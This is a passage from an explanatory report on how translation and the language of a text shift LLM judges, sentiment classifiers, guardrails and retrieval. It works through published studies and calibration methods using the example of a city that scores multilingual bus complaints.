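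A newer model can still mistranslate tone. In Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, GPT-5 translated "Why don't you go get some sleep?" word for word. The English is a caring suggestion, but the Swedish sounds like a real question about why someone isn't sleeping. The exasperation in a polite Turkish wish could be lost in the same way.

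Translation can also change how certain a text sounds. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, found that both human and machine translation can shift a text's overall sentiment, but only machine translation also narrows its range of meaning, especially in words that express knowledge or doubt. The "apparently" in *gelmemiş* expresses this kind of doubt.

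Translation can lose details that have no counterpart in the other language. *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights* (2025) translated Polish clinical notes into English, and both *pacjent* (a male patient) and *pacjentka* (a female patient) became "patient". Translation can also add details. The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it", so an English translation of a complaint about a driver may add a gender that the writer never gave.

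Translation can also get names wrong. Milano and colleagues had to correct country and language names that Google Translate had mistranslated, and the labels often depended on those words. In the bus comments, one mistranslated stop name could split a complaint into two topics, neither common enough to make the top ten.

### A uniform dataset can hide unequal translations

If the city also had comments in Yoruba, the translator would probably handle them less well than the Turkish ones. Yet all the comments would end up in plausible English, with nothing to show which had lost the most in translation. A judge could then apply the same standard to every comment and still treat Yoruba speakers worse.

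*Everything You Need to Know About CS Education* (Dzialets, Potriasaeva et al., 2025) is an example of translating everything first. It reports a survey of 18,032 computer science learners in 173 countries. The questionnaire was available in ten languages, including Turkish, and eight of its 87 questions were open-ended. To unify the data and simplify the analysis, the researchers had GPT-4o translate all the open-ended answers into English before sorting them into topics. Two researchers checked the topics by hand and added new ones where the model had put too many answers under "Other", but the paper doesn't mention any check of the translations.

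Translating first was a reasonable choice for this purpose. Topics such as "Taking breaks and physical activities" don't depend on tone, and an imperfect translation will usually preserve them. Mistranslation is a greater risk when someone compares countries, because the dataset gives more weight to responses from underrepresented countries, including any that are mistranslated. Outsiders also can't repeat the coding from the originals, because participants didn't consent to the release of their individual answers.

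*FAIR* (2025), a study of AI in programming competitions, took more precautions. About 17% of its long questionnaire answers contained text in other languages. The researchers used GPT-4o only to translate, and the people coding the answers could always consult the original for key excerpts.

### Whether judges prefer translated text

Even accurate translations tend to be simpler and more conventional than ordinary text, and to follow the wording of the source closely. Linguists call these features translationese, and several studies suggest that language models rate text that has them more favorably.

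Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, built a test from BELEBELE with ten high-resource, ten mid-resource and ten low-resource languages, and 200 items in each. For every item they took a human-written text and made a second version by back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back again. The two versions differed in length by at most 5%. A judge then chose the better one, and chose again with the order reversed, so that the researchers could discard verdicts that depended on position:

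bias severity = pairs where the judge picks the machine version both times ÷ pairs where it picks the same version both times

If a judge is consistent on 160 of 200 pairs and picks the machine version in 20 of those, its bias severity is 0.125. GPT-4o showed little bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones. The researchers also ran a harder test, in which they edited the machine version to make it wrong. A Qwen3 judge scored as follows on BELEBELE and two other datasets:

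| Dataset | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| BELEBELE (reading test) | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| XL-Sum (news summaries) | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.172 |
| Aya (open-ended answers) | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.272 |

On BELEBELE, the judge preferred the wrong text in about one in eight of its consistent verdicts in low-resource languages. Turkish and English both scored 0.072. The worst result was 0.472, for Yoruba on Aya.

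Factors other than a preference for translationese could contribute to these figures. A judge that reads Yoruba poorly may miss the error, and one that chose at random would score about 0.5. The "human" texts can also be good translations, in which case the comparison is between careful and careless translation. Using a better translation system made little difference, with severity staying between 0.14 and 0.18 across seven systems, including GPT-4o and Google Translate. When the researchers retrained the judge to ignore signs of translation, its BELEBELE score fell to 0.012 in high-resource languages but only to 0.097 in low-resource ones.

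Kunz and colleagues measured the preference more directly. They collected 600 English subtitle sentences that an older translation system, OPUS-MT, had translated into unnatural Swedish. A native speaker wrote a more idiomatic version of each, and GPT-5 produced a third version. The researchers then calculated the probability that each of 16 small models, with up to 12 billion parameters, assigned to each version, averaging per token to reduce the effect of length.

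Seven of the 16 models preferred the human wording to OPUS-MT's in more than half of cases, and none preferred it to GPT-5's that often. When the prompt also included the English sentence, but not the dialogue before it, no model preferred the human wording to either machine translation in more than half of cases. Including the source apparently makes models favor literal wording, which is a reason to be cautious about giving a judge the original and the translation together.

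Preferring GPT-5's version was sometimes reasonable, since the annotator considered it equally acceptable in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. OPUS-MT's sentences are stronger evidence because the researchers chose them for sounding unnatural.

### Mixing originals and translations

If the city translates only the Turkish comments, a difference in scores between the Turkish and English comments could come from the residents' experiences or from the translation. It is hard to predict how translation will affect the scores. A judge rating how well people argue might give translated comments higher scores, while one rating anger might give them lower scores.

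Some residents will also have translated their own comments into English. The *FAIR* researchers allowed translation tools and followed up with participants whose answers looked machine-translated. A city with anonymous comments can't follow up, but it can measure the effect of translation by translating 100 English comments into Turkish and back, then labeling both versions. If labels differ more often between the two versions than between two runs on the same text, that suggests the translation is changing them, although translating twice probably does more damage than translating once.

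Translation affects swap tests as well. If the city translates English comments into Turkish and compares the scores, it is comparing Turkish with English, but also translations with originals. Testing in both directions separates the two. Let *L* be the effect of Turkish on the score, and *T* the effect of being a translation:

Turkish score − English score, for comments first written in English = *L* + *T*

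Turkish score − English score, for comments first written in Turkish = *L* − *T*

If the differences are 0.30 and 0.10 points, then *L* is 0.20 and *T* is 0.10. This assumes that translation has the same effect in both directions, which the results of Havaldar and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

Many multilingual test sets are translated from English, so they measure how a model handles translated Turkish rather than the Turkish residents write. If translated text is easier for models, these tests overstate the models' consistency on real comments. Translation errors can instead make a consistent model look inconsistent. For *PolyMath* (2025), a mathematics test in 18 languages, experts revised GPT-4o's translations because unrevised ones added significant noise. Text from native sources may also be translated. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual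 Large Language Models* (2026) used Pashto Wikipedia as its sample of native writing, but warns that some of the articles may be translations.

### Choosing a procedure

A sensible default is to label the originals with an English instruction, and to translate first only where a trial shows that translation gives more accurate labels. In such a trial, someone who reads Turkish labels 100 of the original comments, and the model labels the same comments twice, once from the Turkish and once from a translation. Suppose the model's two labels differ on 12 comments. If the reader agrees with the label from the translation on eleven and the label from the original on one, that is a good reason to translate first, but a split of seven to five is not.

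For a language that nobody on the staff reads, the city can run both procedures and pay a translator to check the comments where the labels differ. The translator should also check a random sample of the rest, because both procedures can make the same error. Whatever the city chooses, it should store each original next to its translation.

Signs that translating was the wrong choice include the translated comments' scores bunching in the middle of the scale while a Turkish reader's scores for the originals are spread out, more of the translated comments ending up under "Other", and the same stop appearing under two names. If the city reads the originals instead, the warning signs are more refusals or "unclear" labels in one language, and labels that a Turkish reader rejects but that are correct when the comment is translated into English. Turkish instructions are a mistake if the same English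 comment gets a different score when only the instructions change to Turkish.

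## Labelling and scoring items in different languages

After the city chooses which version of each comment the model reads, the model assigns the comment a topic and a severity score. Choosing a topic mostly requires understanding the comment, but scoring severity also requires a threshold between a 3 and a 4, which the model may set differently when the comment is in Turkish.

### The same answers scored in 23 languages

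Zhou and colleagues measured this kind of shift in 23 languages. They gave four LLM judges and four reward models about 400 chatbot answers in each language, split evenly among ordinary chat, harder chat questions designed to mislead a judge, reasoning, and safety.

The half-point difference between Hindi and Italian mentioned earlier is an average that hides large disagreements between judges. The table shows how far each judge's scores in five languages were from its English scores, averaged over the four kinds of question.

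| Language | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | Aya Expanse 32B | M-Prometheus 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | +0.60 | +0.48 | +0.49 | +0.26 |
| Greek | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.24 | +0.18 |
| Arabic | +0.36 | +0.32 | +0.22 | −0.35 |
| Turkish | +0.36 | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.18 |
| Italian | +0.08 | −0.04 | +0.16 | −0.41 |

M-Prometheus, the only one of the four models trained specifically to judge in many languages, scored Turkish below English, while the other three scored it above. If the city replaced Qwen with M-Prometheus, its Turkish scores could fall by about half a point relative to its English ones. The gap also varied with the material, with Turkish averaging 0.39 points above English on the harder chat questions but only 0.05 to 0.10 above it on the other three kinds.

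The reward models followed resource level more closely. The rank correlation between a language's share of a large web crawl and its average reward was −0.81, so languages with less text tended to score higher. There were exceptions, such as Indonesian, which scored as low as Chinese despite having fewer resources. The researchers classed all 23 languages as high- or mid-resource, so the trend may not extend to a low-resource language like Yoruba.

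The 43-point gap in acceptance rates mentioned earlier comes from the harder chat questions, with a single cut-off at the median score. The average gap across all four kinds of question was 33.4 points. The paper contrasts the 43-point gap with pairwise accuracy above 90%, but only one of the eight evaluators averaged more than 90% on the chat and safety questions, while the others averaged 80–88.5%. Still, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points even where accuracy was above 95%.

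The paper also says that the bias persists in "frontier" models, but the two it tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, were both fairly small models from 2025. GPT-4.1-mini had acceptance gaps of 14 to 20 points, and Qwen3-32B had gaps of 30 to 33. We can infer little from these results about the strongest models of late 2026.

### What the test set leaves open

Zhou and colleagues say professional human translators produced the translations in the test set they used, M-RewardBench. But Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), who built it, report in *M-RewardBench* that they used Google Translate, then had people check the results and removed items with several errors. They did not test human-written translations.

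The English texts are originals and nearly all the others are machine translations, so part of the gap between English and Hindi could come from translationese. Translationese can't easily explain the gap between Hindi and Italian, since both sets of texts are translations, unless one set is much better than the other. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the original choice of the better answer in 94–98% of the final items they checked. The translations therefore preserved which answer was better, but may not have preserved how bad the worse one was.

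Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answer in each pair, because good answers tend to cluster at the top of the scale, which would hide differences. They therefore showed only that judges score weak answers more leniently in some languages than in others.

Turkish complaints will not necessarily get higher severity scores. A judge that overlooks faults in a bad answer scores its quality too high, but overlooking the serious part of a complaint makes the severity score too low. The city therefore has to measure the direction of the shift on its own scale.

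### Whether uncertainty explains the shift

Zhou and colleagues suspected that judges are more lenient when they are less sure of a language. They measured uncertainty by how much a text surprises the model:

surprise = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token before seeing it, *p*₂ the probability of the second, and so on. Researchers often divide the total surprise by the number of tokens. But tokenizers split less familiar languages into more pieces, so dividing cancels out much of the difference between languages. For one model, total surprise averaged 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, while surprise per token was almost the same (34.0 and 33.5).

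Languages with more total surprise received higher rewards. The rank correlation was 0.81 when the researchers pooled the four reward models, and between 0.35 and 0.67 for individual models. They also asked Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 to judge each answer five times. Both models gave higher average scores in the languages where their five judgments differed most.

Two further tests suggest that uncertainty is only part of the explanation. In the first, the researchers predicted each score from surprise alone, then from surprise and language together. Adding language significantly improved the prediction in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and question type. It usually explained a further 1–8.5% of the variation in scores, but this reached 19% for Skywork-LLaMA-8B on the harder chat questions.

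The second test checked whether more surprising answers scored higher within a single language, as they should if surprise itself raised scores. On average they did for reasoning and safety, but in both kinds of chat three of the four reward models scored them lower. Total surprise also grows with length, so this test partly measures how the models score long answers. Either way, a city can't correct its Turkish scores just by measuring the model's uncertainty.

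### An earlier test and its low kappa

Fu and Liu's earlier test covered five tasks and five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B. They report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the figures in their main results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

Since every answer in this test was correct, a judge's accuracy *a* is also the share of answers it labelled "correct", which makes it possible to work backwards from kappa to raw agreement:

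agreement between two languages = 1 − 2*a*(1 − *a*)(1 − κ)

The first row of the table is the GPT-3.5 result mentioned earlier, and the others use the same calculation:

| Judge | Task | Accuracy | Kappa | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Reading questions | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Aya Expanse | Summaries | 89.9% | 0.34 | 88% |
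| GPT-4o | Summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 | Summaries | 56.1% | 0.17 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | Translations | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

The inconsistency that Fu and Liu reported is real, since implied agreement averages about 78% over all 25 combinations of model and task. But kappa is a poor guide to where the inconsistency is worst. GPT-4o on summaries has the highest kappa in the study, yet its verdicts differ between two languages about a fifth of the time. Agreement is highest for GPT-3.5 on reading questions, which has one of the lower kappas.

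High agreement can also mislead when one label dominates, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* warns. GPT-3.5 may have reached 96% by approving almost everything, and the test had no wrong answers that would have revealed this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, had an accuracy of 85.5% but a kappa of 0.18 on one test in *When Languages Disagree* (2026), which is mainly about combining verdicts from several languages.

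### Right and wrong answers together

In a later study, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) asked three models to judge answers to 311 exam questions in 23 languages, showing them each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The models were GPT-6.1, Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, which outputs a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text.

| | GPT-6.1 | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
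|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as in English | 97.8% | 93.4% | 85.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa over 23 languages | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Balanced accuracy | 96.1% | 89.6% | 82.9% |
| Cost per 1,000 verdicts | $0.82 | $0.03 | $0.16 |

With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, kappa and raw agreement rank the judges in the same order. GPT-6.1 was nearly consistent, even though it ran at low reasoning effort. The cheaper judges were less consistent, but a team with a hundred thousand comments has a financial reason to prefer them.

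Jev's consistency varied by language. It matched its English verdict 96.8% of the time in Albanian but only 77.5% in Yoruba. Across the low-resource languages, 10.5% of its verdicts were right in English but wrong in the other language, while 1.4% were wrong in English but right in the other language. Most of Jev's new errors came from accepting wrong answers, whereas Qwen's came mostly from rejecting right ones. If the same tendencies held when the city asked each model whether a comment reports a safety problem, Jev would report too many problems in low-resource languages and Qwen too few.

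These results help explain an apparent contradiction in earlier work. Zhou and colleagues found higher scores in lower-resource languages, but other studies, including Fu and Liu's, found lower ones. Fu and Liu used only correct answers, while Zhou and colleagues used only the worse answer in each pair. A judge that is weak in a language may miss both the merits of a good answer and the faults of a bad one, which would produce both results. The reward models' scores fit this explanation, as they varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. The scores from Jev and Qwen, which judged the same mix of right and wrong answers, show that each model can also have its own bias.

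GPT-6.1's consistency on exam answers may not extend to grades. Liu, Fan and Fu also compared the judges' ratings of chatbot responses in 47 language varieties with human ratings on a five-point scale. The correlation was only about 0.3 for all three judges. The researchers didn't measure whether the ratings shifted between languages, so the study doesn't show how GPT-6.1 would score the same comment in English and Turkish.

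Jev's confidence was better at separating right from wrong yes-or-no verdicts than right from wrong grades. It scored 0.84 for verdicts on the exam answers but only 0.55 to 0.60 for grades, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fu and Liu found that yes-or-no verdicts were also more consistent across languages than grades in most cases. For the bus comments, a few specific questions, such as "Did the bus fail to arrive?" and "Was anyone hurt?", are therefore safer than one severity score from 1 to 5. The instruction can stay in English, since translating it changed Jev's balanced accuracy by only 0.2 points.

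### Judging two languages side by side

The city could also show the model two comments at a time and ask which is more severe. This avoids a fixed scale, but can introduce a different bias when the comments are in different languages.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judge models, including GPT-5.1, a right answer and a wrong one, with one in English and the other in another language. They measured how much more accurate each judge was when the right answer was in English. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still mostly chose the English answer, while M-Prometheus mostly chose the one in the other language.

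In this test, judges slightly preferred the less surprising text, with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. But in the scoring test by the other Zhou team, languages with more surprising text scored higher. A city that has checked its judge on single comments can't assume it will be fair in direct comparisons.

Yin found much less preference for either language when the judges could call a tie. When the two answers were English and Chinese versions of the same text, the four judges called a tie 82–98% of the time and chose the Chinese version more often in the remaining cases. All four were still more accurate when everything was in English. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, scored 78.8% in English and 72.8% in Chinese. Allowing ties seems sensible, but it doesn't help a model that understands one of the languages less well.

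### Sentiment labels

Sentiment is a simpler judgment than severity, and recent models label it accurately in well-resourced languages. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) tested Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on French and Japanese product reviews. All three labelled 95–97% of the reviews correctly in both languages.

Claude made more errors on positive French reviews than on negative ones, however. It labelled 234 of 250 positive reviews correctly, compared with 248 of 250 negative ones. Its labels would therefore put the share of positive reviews at 47.2%, when the true figure is 50%. If the model overcounted positive reviews in another language, this small error would appear as a difference between countries. Specialized classifiers can have larger problems. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) found that four of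 them understated or exaggerated the emotional intensity of Bengali text compared with the same text in English.

*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a much larger difference. The study asked questions in eight languages about 20 brands, using chatbots from three providers. A sentiment classifier labelled the 12,933 answers positive, neutral or negative. It rated 36.48% of the English answers negative, but only 0.68% of those in the other seven languages.

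The chatbots may have been more critical in English, or the classifier may have missed criticism in the other languages. One reason to suspect the classifier is that its sentiment training used tweets in eight languages, only one of which, English, was in the study. It also processed at most 512 tokens of each answer, which may cover less of the text in some languages than in others. Because its input didn't identify the brand in question, it could also count criticism of a competitor as a negative answer.

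The answers themselves also differ. The chatbots wrote a new answer in each language instead of translating one, so the English answers could contain more criticism. The study's scores can't distinguish between the two explanations, because each answer was scored only in the language in which the chatbot wrote it. A swap test could distinguish between them. If the classifier rated an English answer negative and its Polish translation neutral, but Polish readers found the translation just as critical, the classifier would be at fault. Żatuchin recommends having people label a sample of answers in every language, but the study includes no such labels.

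The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variation in scores and the brand for 1.5%. Without the English answers, language accounted for 5.1% and brand for 2.2%. If someone had compared brands using scores from different mixes of languages, the differences in scores would have come mainly from the languages.

### Guardrails in English and Farsi

A guardrail is a model that checks a chatbot's answers against a written policy, which is much like labelling comments against a definition of "severe". Mozilla's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, which combines projects by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani, tested three guardrails. The researchers wrote 30 English questions about asylum, with Farsi translations, and put them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small. Each guardrail then judged every answer twice, once against an English policy and once against a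 Farsi version with the same meaning.

Changing only the language of the policy affected the two models very differently. Glider's scores, which range from 0 to 4, changed by two or more points on 36–53% of answers, depending on the chatbot. GPT-5-nano, which only passes or fails an answer, changed its verdict on 10–21%. The GPT-5-nano figures are averages of three runs, but the study doesn't report how often its verdict changed between runs with the same policy, so some of these changes may be noise.

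FlowJudge's scores, which range from 1 to 5, changed by two or more points on at most 3.3% of answers. But its average scores were above 4 for every chatbot in both languages, which left little room for change. The researchers warn that its scores may be stable because it is generally lenient.

Comparing the guardrails with a bilingual researcher's ratings shows how they treated the answers themselves. Both FlowJudge and Glider used the English policy here.

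| Answers | Human, 1–5 | FlowJudge, 1–5 | Human, 0–4 | Glider, 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 3.93 | 4.16 | 3.06 | 2.20 |
| GPT-4o, Farsi | 3.66 | 4.56 | 2.93 | 1.30 |
| Mistral Small, English | 4.10 | 4.20 | 3.30 | 2.46 |
| Mistral Small, Farsi | 3.55 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 2.06 |

The researcher rated the Farsi answers worse than the English ones, but FlowJudge rated the Farsi answers better. Glider also rated the Farsi answers lower, but it greatly exaggerated the difference for GPT-4o. The exact figures are uncertain because one person supplied all the human ratings and there were only 30 questions. Still, they show why a city can't rely on a guardrail's or judge's average score to tell which language has the worse answers.

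The guardrails' written explanations were not reliable either. Glider criticized one answer for misdescribing people whose names didn't appear in it. Fabrications like this were more common when the policy or the answer was in Farsi, which is a problem for staff who don't read the language and would have to rely on the explanation.

### Correcting the scores for each language

If a judge scores one language consistently higher than another, the city can subtract the difference. This is per-language calibration:

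1. Choose a few hundred comments that range from trivial to severe, some first written in English and some in Turkish, and have a professional translate each into the other language.
2. Have the model score both versions with the instruction it will use on the full collection.
3. Calculate the average score for each language and for both together. The language's offset is its own average minus the overall average.
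4. Subtract that offset from every new score in the language.
5. Check the corrected scores on comments that played no part in the earlier steps, using labels from people who read the language.

If the averages are 3.41 in Turkish and 3.25 in English, as in the 23-language test, the overall average is 3.33 and the offsets are +0.08 and −0.08. Subtracting the offsets changes a Turkish score of 4.20 to 4.12 and an English score of 4.20 to 4.28. Using a cut-off of 4.08 for Turkish and 3.92 for English, instead of 4 for both, has the same effect.

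Correcting for a small shift between languages works poorly when the model gives only whole numbers. If a Turkish 4 becomes 3.92 and an English 4 becomes 4.08, a cut-off of 4 excludes every Turkish comment with a score of 4 but keeps the English ones. The city can avoid this by averaging several runs or, if the model provides probabilities, by weighting each grade by its probability. A comment with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3 would score 3.6.

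The calibration set has to contain the same comments in both languages. If the city instead adjusted the scores so that its 900 English and 100 Turkish comments had the same average, it would hide any real difference in how badly the bus service treats the two groups.

The set also has to be large enough to detect the shift. If the difference in score between the two versions of a comment has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the margin of error is about 0.16 points with 100 comments, which is as large as the shift in this example, and about 0.08 points with 400.

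When Zhou and colleagues applied this correction to their reward models, the acceptance gap on the harder chat questions fell from 43 to 13 points, and the average gap fell from 33.4 to 11.6. They also report that the correction removed 100% of the difference in average scores, but this was guaranteed because they subtracted averages calculated from those same scores. The reduction in the acceptance gap may be smaller on new material.

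Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in spread. If scores in one language bunch around the middle, fewer items reach a high cut-off even when the averages are equal. The city could correct for this by rescaling the scores:

corrected score = overall average + (score − language average) × (overall spread ÷ language spread)

Neither correction helps with language effects that vary from item to item. These effects made up 18.8% of the variation left in the reward models' scores after the offset correction.

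Automatic language identification makes mistakes on mixed text, so the city could set aside comments that contain both Turkish and English and have a bilingual reader score those close to the cut-off.

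## Selecting and weighing sources in different languages

When a collection of comments is too large for the context window, a search step selects which ones to pass to the model, and a comment's language can affect whether it is selected. Language can also affect which comments the model relies on when they conflict.

### Which documents get through the search

Suppose an official asks, in English, when the last evening bus leaves. A typical system starts with a retriever, a fast model that turns the question and every comment into lists of numbers. It fetches the 50 comments whose numbers are closest to the question's. A reranker then sorts those 50 by relevance, and only the top five or so reach the language model.

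*All Languages Matter*, from April 2026, tested this arrangement with passages from Wikipedia and about 2,700 factual questions in 13 languages, not including Turkish. The share of around 60% given earlier for English and the language of the question is for the BGE reranker, though the paper's introduction gives it as more than 70% of the top five. For a question about who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*, the reranker's top five passages were all in the language of the question, but none were useful. The passage with the answer ranked tenth.

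A high share of English passages is not necessarily a bias, since they may contain more of the answers. The questions were originally in English, and English Wikipedia is the largest edition. To check, the researchers sorted the 50 candidates by language and took the top five in each. A language model answered the question separately from each group, and the researchers kept the best answer. They scored answers by the percentage of three-character sequences in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6, so the 50 candidates often included better passages that the reranker had left out.

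This comparison overstates what a fairer reranker could achieve. It uses the correct answer to pick the best of up to 13 attempts per question, so some of the gain would appear even if the reranker had no language bias. The researchers also conclude that useful passages were spread across many languages, but they split credit evenly when several languages produced equally good answers, which makes the spread look wider.

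Their proposed fix, LAURA, retrains the reranker on passages that led to correct answers. For each training question, four language models answered from one passage at a time, and the researchers kept the passages whose answers scored above 80 on average. The reranker then learned to rank those passages first, whatever their language. After retraining, it chose fewer passages in English or the question's language, but Llama's answer scores rose only from 48.9 to 49.9 with the BGE reranker and from 47.1 to 49.2 with a Qwen one. These gains are roughly a tenth of the apparent gap. Retraining BGE on general multilingual search data made the answers slightly worse.

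Search engines had this problem before they used language models. Yang, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Multi-EuP*, searched 22,000 speeches from the European Parliament with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. They ran the same 100 debate topics in 24 languages, and the results favored speeches in the language of the query. This is expected, since a keyword search for "bus" doesn't find comments that use the Turkish word *otobüs*. On a scale where 100 means that a relevant speech always came first, English queries scored 62.8 and Polish ones 4.8. Part of the difference comes from the larger number of English speeches, and part from the many endings that Polish words, like Turkish ones, can take, which make exact matches rarer.

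Some preference for the language of the query is reasonable. *MLAIRE* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating multilingual search, cites studies in which people preferred results in the language they had searched in. It also cites evidence that a model is more likely to answer wrongly, or in the wrong language, when the passages and the question are in different languages. These are good reasons to prefer an English passage over its Turkish equivalent when the query is in English. They apply less when a model summarizes comments for an official, because a Turkish comment about a missed bus and an English one are separate reports, and the official reads only the summary.

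A simpler remedy than retraining is to translate the query, search each language separately and give the model a set number of comments from each. *All Languages Matter* tested something similar by sorting the candidates by language, but the model answered from one language group at a time, so the results don't show what happens when it reads all the groups together.

### Two contradictory facts in one collection

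A model can also ignore a document that is already in its context window. In the April 2026 experiment by Östling and Kurfalı described earlier, each collection held up to 34 news articles, or about 25,000 words, in two of five languages: English, German, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. The researchers added a sentence about an invented band, newspaper, company or organization to each of two articles. For example, one sentence named John Delcroft as the original singer of the band Cinderfax, and the other named John Ashwren. They asked the model who the singer was.

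Next they swapped the languages of the two sentences, along with the articles around them, and asked again. A model that answered "Delcroft" both times had based its choice on something other than language, while a model that gave the name in the English article both times, and so changed its answer, had followed the language. The researchers asked about each of 240 such pairs of collections in all five languages, which makes 1,200 comparisons for each of the 12 models.

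With the long collections, GPT-5.2 named both people in 13 of 2,400 queries, and nine of the 12 models never did. When it wasn't told to give only a name, GPT-5.2 named both in 37% of queries on short collections of about 1,000 words. GPT-5-nano did so in 12% of queries on the short collections but 0.4% on the long ones. The researchers didn't test GPT-5.2 on long collections without the instruction, so the rate there could be much lower than 37%.

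### How often language decided the answer

Östling and Kurfalı write that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases, the figure given earlier, but this appears to be an arithmetic mistake. For each pair of languages, they compare the number of cases decided by language with a maximum of 1,200, which is the total for all ten pairs. Each pair has only 120 cases. In their most extreme example from the long collections, GPT-5-mini followed English over Russian 93 times and Russian over English 4 times, so language decided 97 of 120 cases (81%), not 97 of 1,200 (8%).

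The table uses the corrected total for half of the models. The middle columns show the 120 comparisons between English and Turkish in the long collections, and the last column covers all ten language pairs.

| Model | Followed English | Followed Turkish | Neither | Decided by language, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 71 | 5 | 44 | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40 | 15 | 65 | 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 5 | 45 | 70 | 40% |
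| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 25 | 90 | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 14 | 99 | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16 | 19 | 85 | 32% |

Across all 12 models, language decided about 32% of comparisons. Some of these cases may be due to chance, because a model's answer can vary randomly. But random variation would favor each language about equally, whereas GPT-5.2 followed English over Turkish 71 times and Turkish over English only 5 times.

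The 12 models together showed no clear preference between English and Turkish in long collections because their individual preferences offset each other. In the table, eight models, most of them small, favored Turkish, and the other four, including GPT-5.2, favored English. If the city's English and Turkish comments disagreed about a bus time, GPT-5.2 would probably report the English version and GPT-5-nano the Turkish one.

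When the researchers combined the models' results, Russian lost to every other language at every collection length. In the long collections, where language decided between English and Russian, they estimate the odds in favor of English at between 7 to 1 and 38 to 1. Poor comprehension does not explain this, because the models had no comparable trouble finding facts in collections entirely in Russian. The Cyrillic alphabet doesn't easily explain it either, because Chinese also uses a non-Latin script and the models somewhat favored it in the long collections, where the odds of Chinese winning against English were between about even and 3.6 to 1. GPT-5.2 was again an exception, following English over Chinese 72 times and Chinese over English 5 times. Models from China and from Western countries had broadly similar preferences.

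These results have some limits. The researchers ran reasoning models at their lowest effort setting, and more reasoning might reveal more contradictions. All the articles were written in English and translated with Google Translate, so the test compares originals with translations as well as one language with another. The invented people had English-sounding names. The test also asked about a single name, which is a narrower task than listing ten main points. A list of ten points gives a model more room to mention a disagreement, but also more material to leave out.

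### The language of the question

The language of the prompt can change which language a model favors. In comparisons between Turkish and another language where language decided the outcome, GPT-5.2 favored Turkish 23% of the time when Östling and Kurfalı asked in English and 70% when they asked in Turkish. It favored English in at least 87% of the corresponding comparisons involving English, whatever the prompt language.

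Earlier studies had also found that models favor information in the language of the question. In *Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2025), models did this both when retrieving documents and when writing answers, for opinions as well as facts. When no document was in the language of the question, the models favored high-resource languages in their answers.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Languages are Equal*, gave six models eight documents at once, each in a different language and with a different answer. The documents described fictional events in the 22nd century, so the models could not know which answer was right. Overall, the models gave the English document's answer most often, but GPT-4o sometimes favored the language of the question over English. When the question was in Portuguese, its answers scored 48.1 for overlap with the Portuguese document's answer and 35.8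 for overlap with the English one. The prompt allowed the models to list several answers, but this was not enough to make them treat the languages equally.

Newer models still have this preference. Ki and colleagues, whose October 2026 test compared Wikipedia articles in two languages, repeated it on 100 questions with four extra documents from a web search, two in each language. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, did as follows when the fact in question came from the non-English article:

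| English article | Asked in the other language | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the fact out | 96.4% | 95.1% |
| Contradicts the fact | 84.9% | 16.8% |

When asked in English, GPT-5.5 found and understood the fact in the other language in 95.1% of cases, but it mostly stopped reporting the fact once an English article contradicted it. Smaller models had trouble even without a contradiction. In the main test, three open models with 8 billion parameters found the fact 12 to 18 percentage points more often when the question was in the same language as the article that contained it.

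A model can be misled by a false passage in the language of the question even when it can answer correctly from memory. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models a true passage and a false one in different languages, drawn from ten languages including Turkish. On factual questions that it could answer correctly from memory in both languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 79.5% of the time when the question was in the language of the true passage, but only 37.6% when the question was in the language of the false one.

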